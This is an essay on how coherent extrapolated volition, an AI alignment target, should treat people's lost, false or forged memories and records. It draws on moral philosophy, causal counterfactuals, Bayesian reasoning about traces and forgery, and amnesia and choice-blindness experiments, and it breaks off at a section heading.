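# Defining extrapolated human volition when memories or social records change

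## How extrapolated volition is defined and where memory enters

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. It separates what people ask for from what they actually want. Philosophers have used similar ideas for over a century to explain what is good for a person. The idea later entered discussions of artificial intelligence, where people worry that a very capable machine could do great harm by following instructions literally. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a machine should act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

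Any procedure for working out what a person would want has to start from a description of that person, including their memories. Diaries, files and archives matter too, since people learn much of what they know about the past from them. If a memory disappears or somebody forges a file, the procedure starts from a different description and may reach a different result. Hardly anyone has written about this problem directly, though moral philosophy, memory research and bioethics each cover part of it.

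### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who has to choose between box A and box B. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of the boxes. He guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but it is in B. Fred chooses box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for that sense of wanting.

He gives four ways of stating what is wrong with simply handing Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B.

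The four complaints normally agree, so nobody has to choose among them, but they can disagree when someone forgets. Suppose Fred puts box A in a cupboard unopened and then forgets that he ever had a choice. He will not be disappointed or look back, so the first two complaints no longer apply, but the other two still do. This matters because Yudkowsky relies on both kinds of test. He asks what Fred would choose with better information, and he also wants the procedure to heed what people will predictably regret, which only works if they remember what they did.

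The diamond is an easy case because a single fact separates the actual Fred from the Fred who chooses well. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what code he would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer. Different possible Freds would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those Freds as himself. Today's Fred still has relevant wishes, such as not wanting a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

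Yudkowsky uses three rough quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, to describe how far such an answer can be trusted:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out in advance.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person given the banana would not want it, and the same person refused the banana would complain.
- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the volition to the person's present self, together with how firm the steps of the extrapolation are. At short distance the person would readily agree. At medium distance they would need long education and argument, after which the answer would look obvious. At long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

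Distance and spread should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against doing it. When the uncertainty grows too large, Yudkowsky wants the machine to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

### The clauses of the definition

The 2004 definition describes what we would wish under four suppositions. The first is that we "knew more", as in the case of Fred and the diamond. Yudkowsky adds that Fred's volition on this point is muddled if he refuses to consider that he could be wrong, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is, and would still be indignant to find the box empty.

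The second supposition, that we "thought faster", also covers thinking longer and better. For example, someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer that.

The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". People have desires they would rather not have, and the extrapolation takes that wish into account. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates a man named Steve, and the procedure uses "the history of Fred's mind-state" as well as his current mind-state.

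The fourth is that we "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky argues that people do not form their wishes in isolation, so the model has to include how they would influence one another. It need not include every influence, because extrapolated humanity may judge some not worth keeping.

Other clauses cover how to combine many people's volitions. Only wishes that converge and cohere count, and strength matters as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Another clause requires extrapolating people as they would wish. The procedure checks whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out what he wants. A person could presumably use this clause to disown a desire that came from a false memory, but only if he, or his extrapolated self, knew the memory was false.

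Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a later version of the definition. CEV is roughly what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it did, considered all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. It is a target only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with something so complicated, so it is a poor choice for a first attempt.

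The later definition differs from the 2004 one in two ways that bear on memory. The 2004 definition did not specify how much more the extrapolated person "knew", while the later one sets the amount by what the AI knows. If an event left no evidence from which the AI could infer it, the extrapolated person will not know of it either. The later definition also omits the clause about growing up together, which brought other people into the process.

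### What the dynamic starts from

Yudkowsky calls the procedure a dynamic. It needs information about the person, which might be a full readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind. It also uses whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. Then it "does . . . something complicated" and outputs a volition. He points out that calling a process a volition-extrapolating dynamic does not make it one, since someone could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

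An everyday example on Arbital has the same two ingredients. A friend asks for orange juice. You open the refrigerator, find only lemonade, and bring that because you think your friend would want it if they had seen what you saw. Your choice relies on a model of your friend's mind and a fact about the refrigerator, and an error in either could make you bring the wrong drink.

In the Q&A at the end of the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky describes the ideal that the dynamic approximates. One would reach into a person's mind, insert new knowledge, have the person think for a year, and see what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. He expects many fine details of individual minds to only add to spread, or to fail to cohere with the rest of humanity. A single lost memory may therefore not affect CEV as a whole, even if it greatly changes one person's extrapolated volition.

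As for whose minds to read, he would base the first dynamic on humanity's billions "as they exist today". Arbital keeps to the living too, largely on practical grounds: the living take part in the present political process and can object if somebody leaves them out. If the living would on reflection want to include the dead, their extrapolated volitions can decide to do so. (A dead person's starting state would have to come almost wholly from records and from other people's memories, which makes it an extreme version of the problem here.)

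Yudkowsky gives no rule for lost or altered memories in the essay. He uses the word "memory" once, in calling himself a former "protected memory" libertarian, a phrase borrowed from computing. He does not say whether the dynamic should restore forgotten memories before extrapolating a person, whether an implanted memory is part of the person or an error to correct, or which version of a mind to read if somebody has tampered with it. He comes nearest in a passing remark on infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, where he suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds. The phrase "as they exist today" seems to favour extrapolating people without restoring what they have lost, while his mention of the history of Fred's mind seems to favour considering its earlier states. Both passages are about other questions, so neither is strong evidence of his view on memory.

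The dynamic could itself settle how to treat altered memories. Yudkowsky intends the first version only as a way of asking what better version people would want, and the improvements could include a rule about memory. But he also insists that the first version be well defined, since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and he concedes that different acceptable starting definitions might lead to different stable results. People with altered memories would be helping to choose the rule for altered memories, so the designers have to choose a starting state before anyone can make that choice.

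### Older accounts of a person's good

CEV resembles full-information theories in moral philosophy, which define a person's good as what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. In 1971, John Rawls identified a person's good with the plan they would choose after careful reflection, given the relevant facts and a sense of what carrying out the plan would be like. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), treated a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

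Peter Railton's 1986 version adds a step by asking what a fully informed person, free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. An example in the LessWrong post shows why this step is needed. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up. So the theory should ask what the informed version, called an ideal adviser, would advise. The same applies to forgetting. Someone who has forgotten an appointment benefits from checking their diary, even though a version of them who remembers it doesn't need to.

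crazy88 draws a distinction that matters more for memory than for most topics. An idealised agent is a version of a person with certain ideal features, perhaps unlimited logical ability, and it does not matter how the person would come to have them. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after undergoing particular changes, and it need not be ideal in any respect. If one simply stipulates an idealised Fred who knows every fact, it makes little difference to that Fred's knowledge what the actual Fred has forgotten. An extrapolated Fred brings his starting point with him. Yudkowsky's picture is a climb up a mountain "from the foothills of your current self", and a lost memory moves the foothills. Idealisation does not escape the problem entirely, though. Something has to make the all-knowing agent a version of Fred and not of somebody else, and his temperament and attachments,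 which memory helped to form, are the obvious candidates.

Ideal-adviser theorists want to define a person's good, so their theory has to give a plausible answer in every case. crazy88 instead treats individual-level CEV as a technique for estimating that good well enough to build on, and so thinks it may withstand some objections that would defeat a definition, including some that the philosopher David Sobel raised against ideal advisers in 1994. A stronger claim appears on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Its entry on extrapolated volition as a moral theory identifies what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating that person's mind.

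The two readings treat tampering differently. If extrapolation only estimates a person's good, a false memory can distort the estimate but doesn't change the good. If extrapolation defines the good, a false memory could change the good itself. The Alignment Forum entry gives a partial answer, using the example of a pill that makes you want to kill people. Taking the pill would not make killing right, because "right", as you use the word now, refers to the extrapolation of your actual mind, not of the mind the pill would give you. This reassures someone who has not yet taken the pill. It is less clear what to do for someone who took it last week, because the theory ties its answer to a person at a particular moment, and the mind they had before the pill is no longer their present one.

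### Three jobs of memory

A commenter under crazy88's post describes the basic method of CEV. The AI builds a model of how a person decides, separates the person's values from their beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. The commenter's example is a man about to drink a glass of bleach because he believes it is water. Once the AI corrects that belief, the model shows him choosing water. This method assumes that the AI can tell which parts of the model are beliefs and which are values, and the commenter concedes that an accurate model of a human being would be messy. Memories are a large part of the difficulty, because a single memory can belong to both a person's beliefs and their values.

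The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes memory as vital to knowledge of the world and of one's own past, and says it supports people's identities and their ties to one another. In the broadest sense, memory includes any change that experience makes in how a person tends to behave. Philosophers and psychologists commonly distinguish episodic memory (of events one lived through) from semantic memory (of facts), and both from skills such as riding a bicycle.

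None of these papers sorts memory by what it contributes to an extrapolation, so the following division is a proposal. Suppose Fred remembers an afternoon in childhood when his sister showed him that she had hidden the diamond in box B.

The memory is first of all *evidence about the world*, specifically about where the diamond is. If Fred forgets, anyone who knows the location can tell him, and he can then choose a box as well as before.

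It is also *a cause of present feelings and dispositions*. Fred trusts his sister partly because she let him in on the secret. That trust may outlast the memory or fade with it. If the trust fades, telling Fred where the diamond is does not restore it. A cause can also work without conscious recollection. In priming, as the encyclopedia describes it, earlier exposure to one thing changes a person's response to a related one.

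Finally, Fred may *care about the memory in itself*. He may want to go on remembering that afternoon, and might refuse to exchange the memory for an accurate written account. An example in the encyclopedia shows how the two differ. A person who visited the CN Tower as a child, but knows this only because their parents told them later, has a semantic memory of the visit and not an episodic one. Arbital describes the first direction of extrapolation as more true knowledge "of declarative facts and expected outcomes". Fred could learn from such knowledge that the afternoon took place, but it is not obvious that he could regain his episodic memory of it.

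Records divide in a similar way. A trace is anything other than the memory itself from which one can infer a past event, such as a scar, a letter or a witness. A record is a trace that somebody stores outside the brain to preserve information. A ledger is evidence of who owed what to whom. A school textbook helps cause the loyalties and resentments of the people who learned from it, including those who have forgotten its contents. A widow may treasure her husband's letters themselves and have no interest in a perfect transcript.

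Records differ from memories because several people can consult, copy or forge them, and because they do not appear in a readout of anyone's brain. In Yudkowsky's description, they would normally reach the dynamic as part of the AI's general knowledge. Some cognitive scientists would draw the line elsewhere because they think remembering can extend beyond the brain. If they are right, a notebook that a man relies on for everything may be part of the description of him.

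### A function of three inputs

Yudkowsky does not write his dynamic as a formula, but it is easy to put one together from what he says about it:

V = E(S, K, M)

Here V is the person's extrapolated volition and E is the extrapolation dynamic. S is the starting state, which describes the person's memories, feelings and wishes at a stated date, including any wish to be different. K is the knowledge that the AI supplies. M is the modelled interaction with other people, which covers what they would tell the person, argue about with them and remind them of. Thinking faster and becoming more the person one wishes to be are operations that E performs, so they need no separate inputs, although S determines the direction of the second. Because of spread, V will usually be a range of possible volitions, each with a probability. CEV is whatever agreement exists among the Vs of everyone alive.

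When Fred forgets where his sister put the diamond, S becomes a slightly different state, S′. The supplied knowledge repairs the loss for a particular question if E(S′, K, M) gives the same answer as E(S, K, M). The answer about which box to take stays the same because K includes the diamond's location. But the answer about whether to lend his sister money may change, since it could depend on a trust that has faded. Or that answer may stay the same but at a greater distance, because Fred now needs an explanation of why he would want to help her.

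A forged ledger has a different effect. It changes K if the AI has no better evidence, and it changes S for everyone who has read the ledger and believed it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper critical of CEV, observe that the phrase "if we knew more" presupposes accuracy. E cannot supply that accuracy, so if K is false, the dynamic will work out what people would want based on false information.

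The inputs also depend on one another. An AI learns about the past partly from what people remember, so K depends on many people's starting states, and the other people in M have their own memories. If everyone forgets a public event and the archive burns, all three inputs change together, whereas K and M stay almost intact if only one person forgets it.

The formula does not specify which date's state to use as S. If someone lost a memory on Tuesday, E will return an answer for either their Monday state or their Wednesday state.

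## A forgotten fact that other evidence can restore

A man with profound amnesia has two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) uses this example, credited to Paul Romer, to separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and it is equal for the two toasters. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels at the time, and it is much lower for the left toaster.

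The man cannot learn from experience, but it is easy to say what he would want if he knew about the left toaster. Anyone who has seen him gasp can tell him about it, and he will use the one on the right. A note taped to the toaster would work as well as a memory, provided he reads it every morning. In the formula V = E(S, K, M), the knowledge in K makes up for the memory missing from S. The extrapolation distance is short, and there is hardly any spread.

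The case is clear partly because almost nobody wants an electric shock with breakfast. Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as relevant, and they do not claim that pleasure and pain settle every choice.

People with ordinary memories make similar mistakes. In one study, patients in a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the total pain correlated with the average of their ratings at the worst moment and at the end (0.67), but hardly at all with how long the procedure lasted (0.03). In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, yet those patients remembered the whole procedure more favourably.

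The minute-by-minute ratings preserve what memory leaves out. People readily agree that duration matters when it is pointed out to them, so a patient who saw the ratings might well prefer the shorter procedure. An observer can also keep the record. For 53 patients, an observer's estimates of discomfort predicted the patients' later evaluations about as well (0.71) as patients' own ratings did.

### Two ways to take a memory away

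Other forgotten facts are harder for an outsider to discover. Suppose Fred was ill one winter many years ago, and his aunt paid his rent. She has since died, and Fred has forgotten her help. Her son now needs money. Fred would want to repay the favour if he knew about it, but he sees no particular reason to help his cousin.

We can imagine Fred without this memory in two ways. In the first, the aunt paid and only the memory is gone. The bank may still have a record of the payment, and an informed Fred wants to help his cousin. In the second, she never paid, so there is no payment to record and no debt to repay. Fred may have lost his flat that winter, and his life may have gone differently in other ways too.

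von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a formal account of this difference. An *interventional* counterfactual changes one thing by fiat and leaves everything before it alone. A *backtracking* counterfactual keeps the laws of cause and effect intact and alters the earlier conditions until they produce the change.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals*, a set of seminar slides by von Kügelgen (2023), illustrates interventional and backtracking counterfactuals with a firing squad example from Judea Pearl's work on causation. If a court order comes, a captain signals to two riflemen, and the prisoner dies if either of them shoots. In fact the order came and both men shot. The question is what would have happened if rifleman A had not. Under an intervention, A disobeys, but B still shoots and the prisoner dies. Under backtracking, A doesn't shoot because no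 order came, so B doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives. Fred's missing memory raises the same question. Forgetting that his aunt paid corresponds to A disobeying the order, while her never having paid corresponds to the order never coming.

A numerical example by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how far the answers can differ. It has three equations:

X = U₁

Y = X + U₂

Z = X + Y + U₃

The U terms are background influences from outside the model. The example is abstract, but X can stand for the size of the aunt's favour, Y for how strongly Fred remembers it, and Z for how much he wants to do for her family. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms are 1, 1 and −1. What would Z be if Y were 3?

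An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking requires an explanation of why the memory is stronger. If Fred has a better memory, Z is again 3. If the favour was larger instead, X becomes 2 and Z is 4. If both changed by half as much, Z is 3.5, and infinitely many other combinations would also fit Y = 3.

Getting a single answer requires deciding how readily each background condition may vary. With a bell-curve weighting, the average value of Z is 3 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance allowed for the favour divided by the variance allowed for the memory. The choice of r therefore partly determines what Fred is found to want, since Z is close to 3 when r is tiny, 3.5 when r is 1, and nearly 4 when r is very large.

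Backtracking can also fail to give any answer. If a model contains the rule that memories always match events, it cannot produce a case in which Fred's aunt paid but he has forgotten it. The model needs a cause of forgetting, such as age or a head injury.

To extrapolate a person's volition, Yudkowsky imagines inserting new knowledge into their mind, which is an intervention. Fred learns that his aunt paid the rent, and the rest of his history stays the same. On a backtracking reading, Fred most likely knows about the rent because he never forgot. That Fred may have visited his aunt every summer and grown close to his cousin, and he might want to do far more than repay some rent. Intervention seems better for someone who really has forgotten, because it adds a fact to the actual person instead of replacing him with someone who has a different past. But the AI still has to reason backwards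 from the missing memory and any surviving papers to their likely causes before it has a fact to insert.

Asking Fred what he would want if the winter had gone differently may not help much, because people switch between the two readings. In research that von Kügelgen and colleagues review, people backtrack more when asked about the causes of an imagined change, and mostly don't when asked about its effects. Historians have been said to favour backtracking, altering only background conditions that could plausibly have been different.

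### How far traces can restore the fact

Suppose the AI first estimates that about one aunt in twenty would have paid the rent. (All the figures in Fred's case are illustrative.) The odds that Fred's aunt paid it are then 1 to 19. When the AI finds a trace, it uses Bayes' rule to update these odds, multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the trace is if the event happened than if it did not.

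The AI finds three traces:

- The bank has a record of the payment, with a likelihood ratio of 10.
- A friend of the aunt mentions the payment in a letter, with a ratio of 8.
- An old neighbour remembers hearing about it, with a ratio of 5.

If the traces are independent, so that each would be just as likely with or without the others once one knows whether the aunt paid, the AI can multiply the ratios:

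1/19 × 10 × 8 × 5 = 400/19

Odds of 400 to 19 equal a probability of about 95%. No single trace would have been enough. The bank record alone brings the probability to only 34%.

The probability also stays at 34% if the friend and the neighbour know about the payment only because they saw the bank record. They are then repeating one source, so the AI should count the ratio of 10 only once. If it treated the three as independent, it would wrongly arrive at 95%.

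The AI cannot detect the copying from the agreement between the records alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a related result about two variables that always match. Backtracking counterfactuals come out the same whether the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or both have a common cause. To tell whether the letter copies the bank record, the AI needs to know how the letter came about, such as when the friend wrote it and whether she had seen the bank's papers.

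Forgery weakens a trace in another way. Suppose the bank record would exist with probability 0.8 if the aunt paid and 0.08 if she did not, perhaps because a clerk entered the wrong name. That is the ratio of 10. Now suppose that whenever there is no genuine record, there is a 30% chance that someone forges one. The cousin has an obvious motive. The probability of finding a record becomes:

- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if the aunt paid
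- 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.356 if she did not

The ratio drops from 10 to about 2.4. Most of the drop comes from the second line, because a forger has more gaps to fill when nothing happened. If the letter and the neighbour's account are still sound, the AI can be about 84% sure that the aunt paid.

The evidence is much weaker if a single forger may be behind all of it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cousin supplies any of the three traces that are missing, and a 70% chance that he leaves them all alone. The letter and the neighbour's account each have the same probability of 0.8 if the aunt paid, and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.16 if she did not, which match their ratios of 8 and 5. The combined ratio for finding all three traces is then only about 2.2, and the probability that she paid is about 10%. Together, the three traces are weaker evidence than the bank record alone was before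 anyone suspected forgery.

These results depend heavily on how common forgery is. If the chance of a forged bank record is 1% instead of 30%, its ratio falls only from 10 to about 9. Some philosophers think deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated videos, seriously reduce what people can learn from video. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that they may produce more false positives but argues that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. The arithmetic is consistent with either view, depending on how often the kind of record in question is forged.

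### Knowing the truth and knowing what the AI knows

In Arbital's definition of CEV, the extrapolated people have only the AI's knowledge, but where the same entry describes extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right, it refers to a version of the person who "knew all the facts".

While the three sound traces survive, it hardly matters whether we imagine Fred knowing all the facts or only what the AI knows. He would be certain that his aunt paid in the first case and 95% sure in the second, and in both he would want to help the cousin.

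Then a fire destroys the bank's archive and the letter, and the neighbour dies, all before the AI has learned anything from any of them. The aunt still paid the rent, so a Fred who knows all the facts still wants to help. But the AI is back at its starting figure of 5%, and a Fred who knows only what the AI knows probably sees no debt.

Even that figure assumes that the AI knows about the fire. If it doesn't, it will treat the missing traces as evidence that the aunt didn't pay. With the probabilities above, the absence of all three lowers the chance that she paid to about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,650. But the destruction of the papers can also be evidence that she did pay. If someone was ten times as likely to burn them if she had paid as if she hadn't, the burning has a likelihood ratio of 10 and brings the probability back up to 34%.

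Even a highly capable AI may not find a usable trace of a forgotten fact. The philosopher David Lewis gave some reason to hope that traces survive. He thought that a small departure from the laws of nature could change whether an event happens, but that erasing all its traces afterwards would take a large and widespread one, because fingerprints, sounds and light spread out in so many directions. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues from the physics of irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis fails in many ordinary cases. Even if Lewis is right, the surviving trace may be out of the AI's reach, like light that left Fred's street decades ago.

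No machine can carry out an extrapolation that requires all the facts. A machine could at least attempt the AI-relative version, but taken literally, that version makes what Fred wants depend on the condition of a bank's archive. It is more plausible to treat the AI's answer as an estimate of what Fred would want if he knew the truth. The fire then makes the estimate worse without changing what Fred would want. This reading also allows that missing facts could make the AI wrong about Fred, which the literal reading rules out.

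### Averaging over possible pasts

A defender of the AI-relative wording could reply that the AI does not have to pick one past. It can extrapolate a Fred whose aunt paid and a Fred whose aunt did not, and weight them by probability. Yudkowsky suggests something like this for uncertain cases when he speaks of "figuring it both ways and computing the spread". His definition of spread includes outcomes that depend on "deterministic but unknown" facts, and whether the aunt paid is such a fact.

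He gives no formula for spread. For a yes-or-no question, one reasonable measure is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the informed Fred wants to help. This measure is zero when the AI is certain and highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The aunt actually paid in every row below.

| What the AI has to go on | Probability that she paid | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent traces | 95% | 0.04 |
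| Three copies of one source | 34% | 0.23 |
| Three traces, possibly from one forger | 10% | 0.09 |
| No traces, and it knows about the fire | 5% | 0.05 |
| No traces, and it does not know | 0.06% | 0.0006 |

Spread is a useful warning when the AI has some evidence but not enough, and much less useful when all the evidence has gone. The AI that knows about the fire has about as little spread as the AI with three good traces, although they favour opposite answers. The AI that has not heard of the fire has the least spread and is the furthest from the truth, so any safeguard that stops an AI when spread is high would let this one go ahead.

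Without traces, the AI's estimate also depends largely on the comparison group that someone has to choose as its starting point. Suppose the AI had looked only at well-off aunts who lived nearby, and found that one in four would have paid. With all three independent traces, its estimate would be 99% instead of 95%, which makes little practical difference. After the fire, it would be 25% instead of 5%.

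The AI can make more reliable estimates by averaging over a large population. If a million people each have an independent 5% chance of owing such a forgotten debt, the AI can be almost certain that between 49,000 and 51,000 of them do, even if it cannot identify any of them. Yudkowsky likewise expects that the AI might predict some shared volitions of humanity much more reliably than those of any one person. Averaging helps only if the errors are largely independent. A forgery in a public archive that everyone relies on would push all the estimates in the same direction.

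Another way to average fits the words "knew everything the AI knew" more closely. The AI gives one Fred its own probability that the debt is real and asks what he wants to do, instead of extrapolating two Freds who each know what happened. If Fred thinks that failing to repay a real debt is three times as bad as repaying an imaginary one, he will want to pay whenever the probability exceeds 25%. With three copies of one source, the probability is 34%, so he pays, although the most probable informed Fred would not. After the fire, it is 5%, so he still keeps his money. This method gives the AI a definite answer about what to do, with no spread, but only because Fred himself is now uncertain whether the debt is real.

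An uncertain Fred may also want things that neither of the informed Freds would want, such as to ask his aunt's old friends about the debt or to set some money aside in case it is real. Yudkowsky recommends something similar when an extrapolation could have more than one outcome. The AI should keep acceptable options open and not make the decision itself. Keeping Fred's options open does little harm if his cousin can wait. But if the cousin needs the money by Friday, holding it back while Fred makes enquiries amounts to refusing him.

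## Feelings and preferences left by lost or false memories

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. The dynamic examines the history of Fred's mind and finds that Fred simply hates Steve and uses the moral reason as an excuse. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

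He does not say how the hatred began. Suppose it began one night when Steve stole Fred's canoe and left him stranded on a sandbank. Fred might since have lost the memory to a head injury and still hate Steve. Or the theft might never have happened, and one of Steve's rivals might have talked Fred into falsely remembering it.

The murder stays out of Fred's volition either way, because the reason for excluding it is Fred's own view of hatred. The canoe matters more for wishes that Fred does not disown. Suppose he needs a partner for the fishing season. Steve is the best fisherman in the village, but Fred would rather go with almost anyone else, and he sees nothing wrong with avoiding a man he dislikes. When Fred forgot that his aunt had paid his rent, the AI could make up for the loss by telling him. It can also tell him the truth about the canoe, but he may still dislike Steve afterward.

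### Feelings that outlast the memory

The amnesic man with two toasters forgets the shock and has no preference by the next morning, but some real patients behave differently. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, a paper on the neurobiology of emotional memory, describes how the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as he shook her hand. Some time later she was reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the incident. This is a single case, but her reluctance was justified, which is a good reason not to dismiss a feeling merely because the person cannot explain it.

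Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied such feelings under more controlled conditions. They showed sad film clips to patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form lasting memories. The patients, only five according to Medical Xpress (2010), stayed sad well after they had forgotten what was in the clips. The emotion lasted 20 to 30 minutes, according to Memory Key, a website about memory research. After happy clips, healthy volunteers stayed happy for about as long as the patients did, but they got over the sad clips sooner. Forgetting may therefore prolong sadness, though five patients are too few to establish that.

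Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues later found much the same in people with Alzheimer's disease. Discover reports that four of their patients could not recall any details of the sad films, yet all four still felt sad after the memory test, and three still did half an hour later. The researchers suggest that a free-floating emotion, especially a negative one, triggers a search process. If people search for an explanation and settle on the wrong one, they could end up like Fred, attributing a feeling to something that didn't cause it.

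Half an hour of sadness is very different from a ten-year grudge, and a mood alone is not a preference for one thing over another.

### Preferences after a forgotten choice

People often come to like what they chose a little more and what they turned down a little less. The standard explanations assume that they remember choosing. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested whether this also happens to people who forget the choice. Twelve amnesic patients and 12 people of similar age each ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. The experimenter then asked which of two pairs they would rather hang at home, the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th or those they had ranked 6th and 12th. After a short distraction, they ranked all 15 again.

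The gap between the chosen and the rejected prints widened by 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the comparison group. Among the prints they correctly recognized as part of the choice, the comparison group could say which ones they had chosen 91% of the time. The patients could do so 44% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a choice can change what people like even if they don't remember making it. They added that such attitudes may be especially durable because people don't need to remember the reason for them.

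Chen and Risen later found a statistical flaw in this kind of experiment. Suppose someone has always liked print A much more than print B, but carelessly ranks them close together. When they have to choose, they pick A. They are unlikely to make the same mistake in the second ranking, so A goes up and B goes down. It looks as though choosing A changed their taste, but the choice only revealed a preference they already had.

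Lieberman and colleagues also tracked prints that nobody had to choose between, and the rankings of those prints barely changed. That comparison does not remove the flaw, which comes from using the choice itself to sort prints into chosen and rejected groups. The first rankings do seem to have been rough, since in over a third of the choices people picked the pair they had ranked lower.

One way to remove the flaw is to have some people rate everything twice and only then choose. A choice that comes last cannot have caused an earlier change, so any widening of the gap in that order must be an artefact. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues used this method with holiday destinations in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017). Their participants included 12 patients with mild cognitive impairment that mainly affected memory. For choices the patients had forgotten, the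 gap widened a good deal, but no more than when the choice came last. The data were about four times as likely if forgotten choices have no effect as if they have one. Choices the patients remembered did shift their ratings, as they did in healthy people.

This result undermines most of the original evidence, but it does not quite settle the question for severe amnesia because Chammat and colleagues' patients had a milder condition. The researchers also scanned 20 healthy volunteers and found a matching pattern of activity in the left hippocampus during the second rating. They propose that people consult their memory of what they chose and adjust their ratings to fit. If so, erasing the memory would also erase the adjusted preference, the opposite of what happened to Claparède's patient.

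An AI that infers people's preferences from their behaviour could easily make the mistake Chen and Risen describe. If Fred praises a print more warmly after choosing it, the AI might conclude that his values have changed and look for the event that changed them, even though he liked the print all along.

### People misled about their own choice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used a card trick to avoid the problem. Forty people, mostly students, looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but for three of the pairs she secretly handed over the other one. In two thirds of these trials, people neither noticed the swap nor said afterwards that anything had been odd, and they explained why they preferred a face they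 had just turned down.

Later the participants saw the same pairs again and chose a second time, with no swaps. After an ordinary trial, they picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time, and only 43.8% of the time when they had missed the swap. At the end they rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. The face they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points higher than its partner after an ordinary trial, but only 0.2 points higher after a swap. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply, because the experimenter decided which face came back.

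Looking at the rejected face for longer may explain part of the shift in people's preferences, but not all of it. In a second experiment, 20 people held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They later stuck to their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for another 20 people whom the experimenter had tricked. Johansson and colleagues attribute the rest of the shift to people's belief that they had chosen the face. That fits with Chammat and colleagues' finding, because in both experiments people's preferences follow what they think they chose.

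The mistaken belief can also become a mistaken memory. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, ran a computer version with 37 students and tested their memory about 15 minutes later. The students recognised the faces about equally well whether or not there had been a swap. But after a swap they had missed, they correctly remembered whether they had chosen a face only 43.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% after an ordinary trial. Other results are mixed. In a similar experiment by Sagana and colleagues, false feedback did not affect how well people recalled their own numerical ratings.

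If the AI asked one of these students which face they preferred, the student's answer, memory and reasons might all agree and still come from the trick. A video of the first choice would show the student choosing a different face.

### Whether correction removes the effect

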